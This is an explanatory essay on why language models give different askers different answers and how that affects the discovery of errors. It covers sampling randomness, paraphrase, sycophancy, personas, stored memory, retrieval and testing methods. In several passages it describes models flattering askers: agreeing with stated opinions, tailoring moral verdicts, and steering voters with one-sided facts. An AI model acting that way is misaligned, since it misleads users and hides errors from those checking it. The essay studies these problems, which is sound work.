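# Whether an AI model gives everyone the same answer, and what that means for catching its errors

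## How one model comes to give different answers

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one word, or part of a word, at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. People who ask the same model the same question do not always get the same answer, even when only one answer is correct.

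In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with three unfinished sentences about where the Scottish painter Anne Redpath died. The sentences mean the same thing and differ only in phrasing. In their example, the model completes "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh, which is correct, but it completes "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London and "Anne Redpath expired at" with Southampton.

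Suppose two people put this question to a chatbot in separate private conversations, each in their own words, and one reads Edinburgh and the other London. Neither has any sign that something is wrong, because both answers are fluent and name a city where a British painter might well have died. The two people do not know of each other, and nobody compares their conversations. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that each response may look coherent to someone who evaluates it alone, and that the problem becomes clear only when someone considers several conversations together.

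Pres and colleagues trace the problem to the way developers train models. The usual methods score every answer separately, either against a reference answer or with a reward for quality, and then add up the scores. A contradiction between two answers doesn't worsen the total unless one of them also scores badly by itself. Pres and colleagues allow that such training could produce consistent answers with a large enough model and broad enough data. But they also think that developers have nearly used up the text they can easily obtain, and the contradictions persist.

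The variation that matters for catching errors is variation in assertions, meaning claims in a model's answer that can be true or false, such as "Redpath died in London." Tone and length are not assertions. A schoolchild and an art historian might receive answers about Redpath that have hardly a sentence in common but make the same assertion about where she died.

### Where the variation comes from

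Some of the variation in a model's answers is due to chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software normally draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, Edinburgh, a probability of 70%, London 20% and Southampton 10%. Two people who type exactly the same question will then get different cities with probability 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.46, or nearly half the time, even though the model strongly favours the right answer. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but ordinary chatbot users can't change it. A test of whether a model treats two askers differently has to allow for this randomness. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did so in *ConsistencyAI*, a standard test of whether models give different people different facts. As a control, they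 sent each model the same request, with the same description of the asker, 100 times to measure how much its answers vary when nothing about the asker changes.

In the Redpath example, the model's answers differ because of the wording. The three sentences are paraphrases, meaning that they share the same correct answer, and a person would hardly notice the difference between them. Hagström and colleagues suspect that this happens partly because of how models learn. Earlier research had found that models learn the form of sentences sooner than their meaning, so a model may produce a completion that reads smoothly instead of one that is true. "Died at Edinburgh" is clear to a person but isn't idiomatic English, and all the models they examined gave less consistent answers when the phrasing was awkward in this way. Those models are now old and weak, so we have to look to newer tests to see how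 much wording still matters for their successors.

A question can also carry the asker's opinion. If someone writes "I'm fairly sure Redpath died in London, is that right?", the model may agree because the asker seems to believe it. This tendency to shift an answer towards what the asker seems to believe or want is called sycophancy. Pres and colleagues attribute it to training on human preferences, in which developers reward the answers that people like, and people can like agreement more than correction. Researchers measure sycophancy by asking the same question with and without a hint of opinion and seeing how much the answer changes.

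A model may adjust its answer even when the asker has stated no opinion. For example, it may change what it tells someone about the climate after reading "I'm a coal miner from Pennsylvania." Researchers study this with personas, which are descriptions of real or invented askers that they add to a question to see whether the answer changes. The first version of ConsistencyAI used fourteen personas, including an oil executive and a climate activist; the full version draws on a collection of more than 100,000 synthetic Americans whose ages, jobs and home regions follow census data. Banyas and colleagues asked for five facts on each of 15 topics and found that the persona could change the content of the answers as well as their style. However, answers to this task can differ without contradicting each other, since the oil executive and the activist could each receive five true facts and have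 none in common.

Stored memory has much the same effect, but the asker may not know it is there. Many chatbots keep notes from a person's earlier conversations, or a profile with details such as location and occupation, and the software adds these to the model's input along with the new question. For example, a man might tell his chatbot in the spring that he has taken up an all-meat diet and feels wonderful on it. In the autumn he asks whether saturated fat raises cholesterol, and his sister types the same words into a new account. The model receives two different inputs, and if it is sycophantic, the brother may get the more comforting answer. He didn't mention his diet that day and may have forgotten the earlier conversation.

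Many chatbots also search the web and write their answers from the pages they find, so two people can get different answers if their searches return different pages. For example, journalists reported in two different ways a figure from a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of Americans' AI use. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), published by ABC News, reported that 42% of adults who had used chatbots had used them to search for information, while the trade publication Search Engine Journal reported that four in ten US adults use chatbots to get information. Only 49% of adults had ever used a chatbot, so ABC's version means that about 21% of all adults had used one to search for information, about half the share in Search Engine Journal's version. A chatbot that found the ABC article would give about half the figure it would give after finding the other,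 and either answer would cite a respectable source.

Retrieval can also make a model's answers more consistent. Hagström and colleagues tested Atlas, a system that looks up passages before it answers, using 20 Wikipedia passages per question. With 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), Atlas was slightly more consistent across paraphrases than LLaMA, a model without retrieval that has 65 billion. Interfering with the passages changed both the consistency and the accuracy of the answers. So retrieval helps most when differently worded questions lead to the same relevant documents, which isn't guaranteed on the open web, where pages and rankings change from day to day.

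A model's answer can depend on the language of the question, because what people write about a subject varies from one language to another. Russian schoolbooks have traditionally credited Alexander Popov with inventing radio, while Italian ones have credited Guglielmo Marconi. A model that has learned from both may name Popov to someone who asks in Russian and Marconi to someone who asks in Italian. Few people would notice the difference, because few would ask the same question in both languages.

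Finally, companies change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Pres and colleagues recall that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after users grew frustrated with its sycophancy. If one person asked ChatGPT for an opinion of a business plan just before the withdrawal, and a friend asked about the same plan just after it, they would have gotten answers from different models. This is variation between two models rather than within one, but neither person could have known that, since both saw the same name on the screen.

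Several of these causes usually act together, so a single pair of conflicting answers seldom shows which was responsible. If the brother and sister get different answers about cholesterol, the reason may be his stored notes, different search results, or randomness in how the model generates answers. To separate the causes, a tester has to change one thing at a time and repeat each version of the question often enough to distinguish a real effect from chance.

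### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency is agreement between the assertions a model makes in related cases, whether or not they are true. Accuracy is the share of its assertions that are true. It is unsafe to infer that a language model's answers are true because they are consistent. People easily confuse consistency with accuracy because, in ordinary life, a witness who keeps changing the story is probably not telling the truth, and one who sticks to it seems more credible. The table below shows what three people might read if each asked the same model where Redpath died.

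| | Someone gets the right answer | Nobody gets the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answers agree** | Edinburgh, Edinburgh, Edinburgh | London, London, London |
| **The answers conflict** | Edinburgh, London, Southampton | London, Southampton, Glasgow |

The model that answers London three times is consistent but wrong every time. A wrong answer that a model repeats whenever anyone asks is a self-consistent error, and asking again will not reveal it. The model that answers Edinburgh, London and Southampton is completely inconsistent, but it gives one asker in three the right answer.

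When a question has a single correct answer, a model that is always right is also consistent, but a model can also be consistent by repeating the same wrong answer. Conflicting answers show that there is an error. If the model tells one person Edinburgh and another London, at least one of those answers is false, although the conflict alone does not show which.

Researchers usually score consistency by comparing answers in pairs. Three answers make three pairs. In the top row of the table all three pairs agree, and in the bottom row none do. If two people read Edinburgh and the third read London, only one of the three pairs would agree, although two of the three answers would be right. Consistency and accuracy scores for the same answers can therefore differ widely, so neither can replace the other.

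The comparison must also be based on content. Hagström and colleagues note that their test, which matches words exactly, includes both "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as possible birthplaces. A model that answered "Glasgow" to one wording of a question and "Scotland" to another would count as inconsistent, though both answers could be true of the same person.

In their tests, the largest LLaMA model was right 75% of the time with one standard wording per fact, averaged over 30 kinds of fact. It gave the right answer under every wording for only 43% of the people and things tested. A tester who measured accuracy with only the standard wording would have credited the model with much knowledge that it failed to show when questions were reworded. These figures are for a 2023 model and are no guide to current ones, but any model can have a gap between the two measures.

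Banyas and colleagues also treat consistency and accuracy separately, and their test does not check whether the facts in an answer are true. They argue that consistency is worth measuring for its own sake because a selection of true facts can mislead, so two groups of people could form opposing pictures of the world without either having read a false sentence.

### How many people ask

OpenAI announced at its developer conference in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users. OpenAI's summary, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), gives this as a total, but *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026), in the Belgrade newspaper Politika, gives it as the number of weekly users.

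About one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT seeks information (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*), roughly the same share as asks for help with writing. In the same data, a larger share, 28.1% in September 2026, asks for practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and questions about health and fitness (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Answers to requests for guidance also make many claims, so close to half of consumer use depends on whether the model's claims are true. The percentages come from an automatic classification of a million messages a month, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, which leaves out most use by businesses.

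Health is the subject people raise most often. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of American volunteers shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, and about one in ten was mainly about health and medicine. News is a smaller but growing use. A University of Oxford survey in 48 countries and territories found that the share of people who get news from a chatbot each week has risen from 7% to 10%. Many others read a model's answers without opening a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

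Hardly any of a model's users see what it told the others. When an encyclopaedia prints a mistake, it appears in every copy, and any reader who recognizes it can report it. A chatbot's mistake may appear in only one conversation, seen only by the person least able to recognize it. This difference underlies the claim that people can catch a model's errors only if it tells everyone the same thing.

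## Does variation hide errors or expose them?

Suppose a chatbot tells a schoolchild that Anne Redpath died in London. The child doesn't know the answer and will probably believe it. A curator at an Edinburgh gallery would spot the mistake at once, and might complain to the company or warn her colleagues. But if the chatbot gives her the right city, she never sees the mistake, and the child goes on believing that Redpath died in London.

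The argument against variation generalizes from cases like this. It assumes that many errors come to light because someone other than the person misled notices them, which can be called checking by many readers. It also assumes that such checking can happen only if the same wrong assertion reaches someone who knows better, and that private, varying answers often prevent this. If all three assumptions hold, a model that varies its assertions will retain errors that would have come to light in a model that doesn't.

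The closest statement of the argument concerns advertising. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, point out that the advertising industry has mostly policed itself by responding to complaints, which have tended to come from concerned third parties. For example, a financial adviser reports an ad for a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher reports a fashion ad that exploits teenagers' worries about their bodies. Neither is likely to fall for the ad. If advertisers show the tax ad only to people in financial trouble and the fashion ad only to teenagers, the adviser and the teacher may never see them. Milano and colleagues call this loss of shared context epistemic fragmentation and expect it wherever a system personalizes what each user sees.

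Epistemic fragmentation is easy to confuse with the more familiar problem of filter bubbles. In *Your Own Private Truman Show*, Bergstrom and West fear that personalized language models will enclose each of us in a bubble of material made to suit our beliefs. A person can escape a bubble by reading more widely and still not know what the chatbot tells other people. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) contrasts this with social media, where people share a platform. A false post that spreads there may reach someone who can refute it.

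Other writers on AI have made related arguments. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) warns that a single system could tell personalized lies to millions of people. It proposes bodies to judge the statements that people report, which presupposes that somebody notices them. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that independent evaluators measure how much AI systems contradict themselves with different audiences, and that a law might forbid systematic contradictions. Finnveden's *Project ideas* floats a similar rule for AI content that political campaigns pay for. These two proposals are meant to limit persuasion, such as a campaign chatbot that promises lower taxes to one voter and higher spending to another. Milano and colleagues are more concerned with who is in a position to notice.

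### The argument in numbers

An error is more likely to be caught when more people receive it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people ask a question and all get the same wrong answer. Catching the error takes only one person who recognizes it and reports it to someone who can correct it for everybody. If 4% of askers recognize the error and 5% of those report it, each asker has a 0.2% chance of catching it. The chance that nobody does is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%, so the chance that somebody does is 86.5%.

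Now suppose the model gives 50 different wrong answers, each to 20 people. The chance that somebody catches any particular one is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or 3.9%. The chance that somebody catches at least one error is still 86.5%, because the same 1,000 people are checking with the same chance of success, but each correction now helps only 20 people. On average, about two of the 50 errors are caught and 39 people benefit, compared with 865 when everyone receives the same wrong answer.

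Some variation is harmless. If each person who sees an error has a 0.2% chance of catching it, 347 people must see it for an even chance of discovery, and about 1,500 for a 95% chance. If a million people ask a question and receive 50 different wrong answers in equal numbers, 20,000 people see each one and someone will almost certainly catch it. Variation does the most harm when only a few hundred or a few thousand people ask a question, such as one about an uncommon drug interaction or a small town's planning rules.

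Variation can hide errors even more when the answer depends on who is asking. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 askers are experts with a 4% chance each of catching the error, and that the other 950 have no chance. The average chance is still 0.2%. If everyone receives the wrong answer, at least one expert catches it with probability 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. But if the model gives the 50 experts the right answer and the other 950 the wrong one, no expert sees the error, and the chance of catching it falls to zero.

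A model could end up giving experts better answers than other people without anyone intending it. A cardiologist who asks about "statin-associated myopathy" and a patient who asks why his legs ache since he started the new pills may get answers of different quality, because the model learned from different kinds of text about each. Tests with different askers could show whether current models do this. A model that gives correct answers only to the 50 experts among 1,000 people is more accurate than one that misleads all 1,000. But a hospital that asked its cardiologists to try the model before offering it to patients would get only favorable reports.

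### Catching errors by comparing answers

Variation also helps people without expertise notice errors, since anyone who sees two conflicting answers can tell that at least one is wrong. If a model gives 20% of askers the same wrong answer and the rest the right one, two askers picked at random will have conflicting answers with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. Eight such pairs are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one conflict. If everyone receives the same wrong answer, no number of comparisons will reveal the error.

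The table applies both kinds of checking to the same 1,000 askers.

| What the 1,000 askers receive | Chance that a reader catches a given error | Chance that two random askers have conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer for everyone | 86.5% | 0% |
| The same wrong answer for 200, the right one for 800 | 33% | 32% |
| 50 different wrong answers, 20 people each | 3.9% | 98% |
| The right answer for 50 experts, one wrong answer for the other 950 | 0% | 9.5% |

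Errors that individual readers miss tend to be ones that comparing answers can catch, and vice versa. Fifty scattered errors are nearly invisible to individual readers, but almost any two people who compared notes would find that something was wrong. Even the error that never reaches an expert produces a conflict in about one pair of readers in ten, so comparing thirty random pairs would expose it with a probability of about 95%. By this arithmetic, checking by many readers works only if the model tells everyone the same thing, while checking by comparison works only if the answers vary and somebody puts them side by side. If nobody does, the variation still makes errors harder for individual readers to catch, but it doesn't help expose them.

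Comparing answers gives less information than an expert's report. The curator who recognizes "London" as wrong can also supply the right answer, whereas two people with conflicting answers still have to look it up.

A person can also compare answers alone, by asking again or by asking related questions. Evans and colleagues describe a version of this called truthfulness amplification, in which the user asks several follow-up questions and checks whether the answers fit the original one. They note that this depends on the system's errors on different questions being at least partly independent. If a system errs independently on 20% of questions, it will get three related ones all wrong only 0.8% of the time. But if one mistaken belief lies behind all three answers, they will agree with one another and reassure the user. Asking again also doesn't help when the answer depends on who is asking.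 Each of the 950 non-experts could ask ten times and get the same wrong answer each time.

### Do people report, correct and compare?

A 0.2% chance of catching an error is only a guess, and there are reasons to think the real figure is often lower. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) considers a person who asks a question, receives a single response and must judge it unaided. The researchers planted isolated errors that they considered easy to detect, and acknowledged that errors in real conversations are likely to be much harder to identify. They also avoided showing participants all the versions of a response one after another, because they expected comparison to make the differences too obvious.

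Recognizing an error also does little to help others unless the person reports it, and developers need these reports because testing before release can't find everything. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that states a serious falsehood on one input in 1,000. Testers would need thousands of inputs just to estimate that rate, and those inputs should resemble what real users ask. User reports already involve such inputs because they come from real use.

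*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) presents Deblinder, a tool that helps developers combine hundreds or thousands of written descriptions of failures and check whether they point to a systematic fault. This favours errors that recur in the same form. If ten people complain that a chatbot gave the wrong place for Redpath's death, the complaints are plainly about one fault when the chatbot said London every time, but may look like unrelated slips when it named ten different cities. How much variation hides errors at this stage depends partly on how developers sort the reports. A developer who sorted these by question instead of by answer would notice that the model doesn't know where Redpath died.

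Variation also makes a single report less convincing. If a journalist writes that a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a common painkiller, readers will ask it themselves. If they all see the same wrong dose, their results confirm the story and other newspapers can repeat it, but if most of them see the right dose, they may conclude that the journalist was mistaken or that the company has already fixed the fault. Evans and colleagues suggest recording everything an AI system says, with enough context for an adjudicator to assess a statement if someone challenges it. When a model's answers vary, this record may be the only proof that it gave the disputed answer.

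A single correction may not serve everybody, either. An encyclopaedia's editors can change a sentence for every later reader, but a language model has no such sentence to change. Pres and colleagues distinguish between a model that has merely memorized a new fact and one that has also adjusted its answers to everything the fact implies. In their example, a model learns the invented fact that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. A developer who corrects the answer to "Where did Anne Redpath die?" can't assume that the model will now complete "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with "Edinburgh". The correction may therefore miss some of the people who later ask the same question in other words, and it does nothing for those who have already read the wrong answer and left.

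Other people may be able to warn users about a chatbot's errors. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that human intermediaries who contest information in public may regulate it better than technical and legal uses of AI. If a pharmacist knows that a popular chatbot gives everyone the same wrong dose for a drug, she can warn every customer who buys it, even those who never mention the chatbot. If the dose varies, she has to ask each customer what dose the chatbot gave.

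Ordinary users rarely have a chance to compare answers. Two friends might discover in conversation that a chatbot has told them different things, but only if they asked the same question and both remember the answer. The people who compare answers systematically are researchers, journalists and the developers.

Software could do some of the comparing. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) recommends that developers not personalize answers when a user asks for information, and proposes that the system generate several responses to each question and choose among them by majority vote. If each response has an independent 20% chance of being wrong in the same way, a vote among five reduces the chance of a wrong answer to 5.8%. But if each response has a 60% chance of being wrong, the vote raises it to 68%, and the user never learns that the responses disagreed. Showing the user that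 the vote was three to two would warn them that the answer may be wrong. A vote would not help the 950 non-experts, because the software would generate all five responses for the same asker and all five would be wrong.

### When everyone is wrong together

The strongest argument for variation is that when everyone gets the same answer, a wrong answer misleads everyone at once. Computer scientists call a related danger algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmers who plant a single variety of a crop and can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being wrong about when to sow wheat. If it draws an answer separately for each of 1,000 farmers, about 200 will sow at the wrong time. If it gives them all the same answer, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is 200 mistaken farmers in both cases, but a country can make up for 200 poor harvests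 much more easily than for 1,000.

The usual reply is that people are more likely to notice an error that everyone shares. With the 0.2% chance used above, a wrong answer given to everyone goes unnoticed 13.5% of the time, so the average number of farmers who remain mistaken falls from 200 to 27. When the model draws each answer separately, the 200 people who receive the wrong one together have only a 33% chance of catching it, and on average 134 remain mistaken. This reply depends on the correction arriving before the farmers sow, and on the farmers not comparing answers, because a few conversations at the market would probably reveal the disagreement.

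Evans and colleagues face a similar objection to their own proposal. If truthfulness standards lead people to trust AI systems more, people will risk more on what the systems say, and the occasional falsehood may do greater harm. They reply that frequent small harms could add up to more than rare large ones, and that people should take extra precautions when the stakes are high. By the same reasoning, uniform answers make sense for most factual questions, but a hospital or a central bank should still check an important answer against an independent source.

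The reply fails when readers share the model's mistake. Evans and colleagues note that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would repeat common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Someone who already believes this won't report it, and will probably take the answer as confirmation. The reply is also weak for questions that hardly anyone can judge. Evans and colleagues compare people faced with a much more capable AI system to a hunter-gatherer who is told that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Adding more readers who can't judge the answer doesn't help. A uniform wrong answer on such a subject could last for years, as could any self-consistent error, whereas contradictory answers would at least show that something was wrong.

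Even when no reader can recognize an error, a different company's model may give a conflicting answer. If a second model is wrong on 20% of questions, and its errors are independent of the first model's, it will contradict the first model's errors at least 80% of the time. Evans and colleagues propose a similar comparison for deciding whether a falsehood was negligent, based on whether other AI systems would have made more truthful claims in the same situation. They concede that the test fails if all the systems in a field have similar incentives and so make similar false statements.

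There is reason to think that different companies' models share errors. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, an opinion piece, observes that the few institutions at the frontier of AI use substantially overlapping training data and methods, because their researchers come largely from the same small labour market. If two models learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, their agreement is not independent confirmation, just as two newspapers printing the same agency report do not confirm each other.

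The risk of monoculture is therefore a better reason to keep different companies' models different than to let each model give inconsistent answers. A company can make its model give everyone the same date for sowing wheat without changing the answers its competitors' models give. A farmer can then usefully compare the answers from two companies' models, and an agronomist who consults either model will get the same answer as the farmers who use it.

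### What happened with targeted advertising

Online advertising is a case in which people lost the ability to see what others were seeing and tried to restore it. Everyone who buys a printed newspaper sees the same advertisements, but readers of its website may each see different ones. A political campaign can therefore tell each group of voters something that its opponents and other voters never hear. In the best-known example, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used data from 87 million Facebook profiles, without the users' consent, to help Donald Trump's 2016 campaign target voters (Milano, Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2021, *Targeted ads isolate and divide us even when they're not political*).

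In response, some broadcasters asked their audiences to send in the targeted ads from their social media feeds, and then showed them to the public. Campaign groups and academics analysed targeting in more detail and, as Milano and colleagues report, exposed ads that could be harmful or untrue. These manual efforts restored checking by many readers, because people whom the advertiser had not chosen could now see an ad and object to it.

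The Markup, an American investigative news organization, tried to do the same thing systematically. Its Citizen Browser project set out to pay a representative sample of internet users to install a special browser, so that researchers could see which ads the platforms showed different groups. According to Milano and colleagues, Facebook moved to shut the project down on privacy grounds.

The platforms also set up public archives of ads. Milano and colleagues consider these inadequate because the platforms gave outside organizations no specific tools for reporting how campaigns targeted different groups. A teacher can look up an ad in such an archive but can't find out whether the advertiser aimed it at her pupils. The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, sought to solve part of this problem with searchable archives that include information about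 the groups who receive each ad.

It is harder to say whether the archives reduced the number of false ads, because Milano and colleagues don't report how many the archives exposed or how many were withdrawn by advertisers. The evidence does support the conclusion that outsiders can find false and harmful ads once they can see them. It also suggests that an archive is of limited use without information about who saw which ads, and that companies may resist giving outsiders access.

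Milano and colleagues also propose making the targeting less exact, so that some people outside the intended group see each ad. In the example of the 50 experts, if five of them received the answer that the model gives everyone else, the chance that an expert catches the error would rise from zero to 18%. A company could get the same benefit without deliberately misleading doctors by showing them a sample of what its chatbot tells patients and asking them to mark the mistakes.

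A public archive of chatbot answers would be much more intrusive than an archive of ads. An advertiser writes an ad for many people, but a chatbot's answer is part of a conversation that may be about the user's illness or marriage. Search engines have already indexed ChatGPT queries that users had shared, and *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* notes that some contained highly private information.

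Anyone can question a chatbot, so outsiders can find out roughly what it tells patients without waiting for a patient to share a conversation. The Advertising Standards Authority, Britain's advertising watchdog, used a similar method when it created avatars that posed as children to monitor which ads a child would see online. Researchers do much the same with language models when they add personas to a question. They can send an invented patient's question to a chatbot a hundred times without risking anyone's privacy, but the chatbot will have none of the memories it may have stored about a real patient over a year of conversations.

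## Deciding what must stay the same

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot the same question about a heart drug twice, once as an invented patient and once as an invented cardiologist. The answer to the patient can reasonably be longer and avoid technical terms, but if the two answers give different maximum doses, at least one is probably wrong. Before running any test, the tester needs to write down what may change between askers and what must stay the same, because almost any difference can look reasonable afterwards. A tester who has already seen that the patient was given a lower maximum dose may decide that the lower dose was a sensible precaution.

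### Invariance and equivariance

Two ideas from mathematics make such a rule more precise. In the notation of Pres and colleagues, x is the input to a model, f(x) is its output, and g is a change to the input. The output is invariant under that change if

f(g(x)) = f(x).

For example, someone who asks a station clerk "When does the last train to Leeds leave?" should hear the same time as someone who asks "How late can I get a train to Leeds?" Here g is the rewording.

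The output is equivariant if changing the input produces a corresponding change, g′, in the output:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)).

Some answers should change when the question changes. If four people need 300 grams of rice, eight people need 600, so a cooking app that recommends 300 grams for both groups is wrong. A tester who treats every difference as an error will miss this kind of mistake and will also mark correct answers as errors.

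The invariance equation is more useful when applied to assertions than to whole texts. If A picks out the assertion that answers the question, the requirement becomes A(f(g(x))) = A(f(x)), and the rest of the text can vary. Read literally, the original equation requires two identical texts, which is far too strict. For sycophancy, Pres and colleagues ask only that the two answers mean the same thing, but even that is too strict when one asker wants much more detail than another.

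Pres and colleagues write the condition as P(· | b, q) ≈ P(· | b′, q), where q is a question and b and b′ are two askers' backgrounds. Each possible answer should be about as likely for one background as for the other. A model can meet this condition and still, by chance, give two askers contradictory answers. Equal probabilities are enough if the aim is to test whether the model favours one group, but relying on many readers to catch errors requires more, because an expert can report only the answer she receives.

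A model could also pass by telling everyone to consult a professional. Pres and colleagues warn of such empty solutions when discussing how to train models for consistency. A tester can guard against them by specifying what an answer must contain.

Pres and colleagues want answers to stay the same across backgrounds only when the background is irrelevant to the task. The equations don't specify which backgrounds are irrelevant, so somebody has to decide that for each question.

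### Five layers of an answer

The tester can decide more easily by separating an answer into layers. Suppose someone asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. A good answer makes assertions, such as that some bacteria survive cooking as spores and can produce a toxin that reheating may not destroy. It also includes some facts about rice and leaves out others, expresses a degree of confidence, advises throwing the rice away, and has a style.

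Whether reheating destroys the toxin doesn't depend on who asks, so the model should give everyone the same answer on that point. Most apparent exceptions are incomplete questions. "Is the shop open now?" has different correct answers in Lisbon and Tokyo because the person means a particular place and time without stating them. Once the tester states both, the answer should no longer depend on who asks.

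Answers can't all include exactly the same facts, because a restaurant manager needs storage times and a parent may need to know the symptoms of food poisoning. But letting the facts vary freely is risky, because a reader who knows the subject will notice a false statement more easily than a missing one. A workable compromise is to list a few core facts that every answer to a given question must include, and let the rest vary. A fact belongs on the list if leaving it out would probably change what a person does. For the rice, one such fact is that reheating may not make it safe.

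Stated confidence is a claim about the evidence, so it should stay fixed too. If the model tells a chef that the rice is "possibly" unsafe and a nervous student that it is "almost certainly" unsafe, it has given them different accounts of the same research. The wording can differ, since "one in five" and "20%" mean the same. Confidence can also change when the asker supplies evidence. Someone who writes "I think Redpath died in London" gives the model hardly any reason to change its answer, but copying out her death certificate would give it a good one. A rule against responding to anything the asker says would force the model to ignore the certificate.

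Advice should often vary, because it depends on what people want and can do as well as on the facts. A hiker with no other food might reasonably take a risk that makes no sense for someone who lives next to a supermarket. Any difference should come from something relevant that the asker has told the model. But the model may also tell one person to throw the rice away and another to reheat it because it has given them conflicting accounts of the toxin. The tester can detect this by asking for the reasons, which should agree even when the recommendations don't.

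There is little reason to keep style the same, but changing it can affect the other layers. A short answer may leave out an important exception, and a reassuring one may sound more certain. ConsistencyAI reports that minors got simpler answers. A tester would need to check whether those answers had lost only difficult words or core facts as well.

### Hard cases

The correct dose of a drug can differ from child to child. Suppose the right single dose of a medicine is 15 milligrams per kilogram. A child who weighs 10 kilograms needs 150 milligrams and one who weighs 20 kilograms needs 300, so the dose should be equivariant with weight. It should be invariant to the parent's job, politeness and opinion about the dose. For the smaller child, a nurse might get the answer as 150 milligrams and a father as 6.25 millilitres of a syrup that contains 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. These are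 the same dose, but a program that compares only the numbers would report a contradiction. If the father doesn't give a weight, the model should ask for it or explain how to work out the dose rather than guess.

The correct answer to "Can I record a phone call without telling the other person?" depends on location. New York generally requires the consent of one person on the call, and California requires everyone's. A model that guesses the asker's location from a stored profile may tell one person yes and another no, and neither will know why. Naming the place in the answer would be better: "In New York, yes; in California, everyone has to agree." The model can give everybody that answer, and a Californian lawyer who reads it can tell whether the part about California is right. She couldn't check a bare "yes" without knowing which state it applied to.

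Simplified explanations are harder to judge. A teacher may tell a child that water boils at 100 °C, although this is true only at normal sea-level pressure. In La Paz, more than 3,600 metres up, it boils at about 88 °C, so the simplification could mislead someone cooking beans there, though it does no harm to a child in Liverpool. The tester should therefore ask whether the simple version would lead this asker to a wrong conclusion in any likely use. Often the model can avoid the problem with a looser statement that is still true, such as "about 100 °C at sea level". A rule that excuses simplifications too readily also weakens checking by many readers, because experts may mistake a real error in an answer written for a child for a deliberate simplification and not report it.

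Suppose two voters ask for five facts about raising the minimum wage. A shop owner receives five about higher costs and lost jobs, and a cashier receives five about higher pay and lower poverty. All ten facts are true and none contradicts another, so a test of assertions alone would find nothing wrong. But both voters made the same request, and each received only one side of the argument. According to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the rules OpenAI published in February 2025 prohibit steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting key perspectives.

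A tester can look for such steering by mixing the ten facts and asking people who don't know which voter received each one to mark it as favouring or opposing the rise. If the model chose which side each fact favoured by tossing a fair coin, all ten would match the voters' presumed interests about once in 1,024 attempts. A tester who examines thousands of pairs will therefore find a few such matches by chance, so any suspicious pair needs to be tested again. The remedy is to include the best estimates of the effects on both jobs and pay in the core facts, while still letting the shop owner get more detail about costs.

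On a contested moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, the tester can't look up the right answer, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one. The model's factual claims, such as how much methane cattle produce, should still be the same for everyone. On the moral question itself, the model could give everyone the same survey of the arguments, or it could reason from the asker's own values. Pres and colleagues describe a version of the second approach in which people who state the same values get answers that agree in substance, and the model doesn't impose one group's values on another. They add that users should supply or consent to the profile of their values, and that developers shouldn't infer it from protected attributes such as race.

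Their formula is stricter than some testers will want. Where two groups' principles call for different behaviour, it requires each answer to satisfy its own group's principles and fail the other's. Taken strictly, this would penalize a balanced answer that both a vegetarian and a butcher could accept. A conditional statement avoids much of the difficulty. The model can tell both of them that if animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, factory farming is very hard to defend, and both can dispute the reasoning. If the model tells the vegetarian that eating meat is wrong and the butcher that it's fine, without mentioning any such premise, it is probably flattering them.

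### Should medical answers depend on the language?

Experts can disagree about what should stay the same. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States: 170 in medicine, 121 in natural language processing (the field that develops language models) and 57 in anthropology. Respondents chose whether medical answers should rest on current scientific knowledge regardless of the language used, or reflect the prevailing medical approaches in that language's culture.

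At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation. The medical professionals were divided: 65% chose consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Language researchers leaned towards consistency, averaging 61% across the three countries. Of the six national groups of medical professionals and language researchers, only the German medical group differed significantly from an even split. The groups were small. The American medical group had 53 respondents, which gives its figure a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

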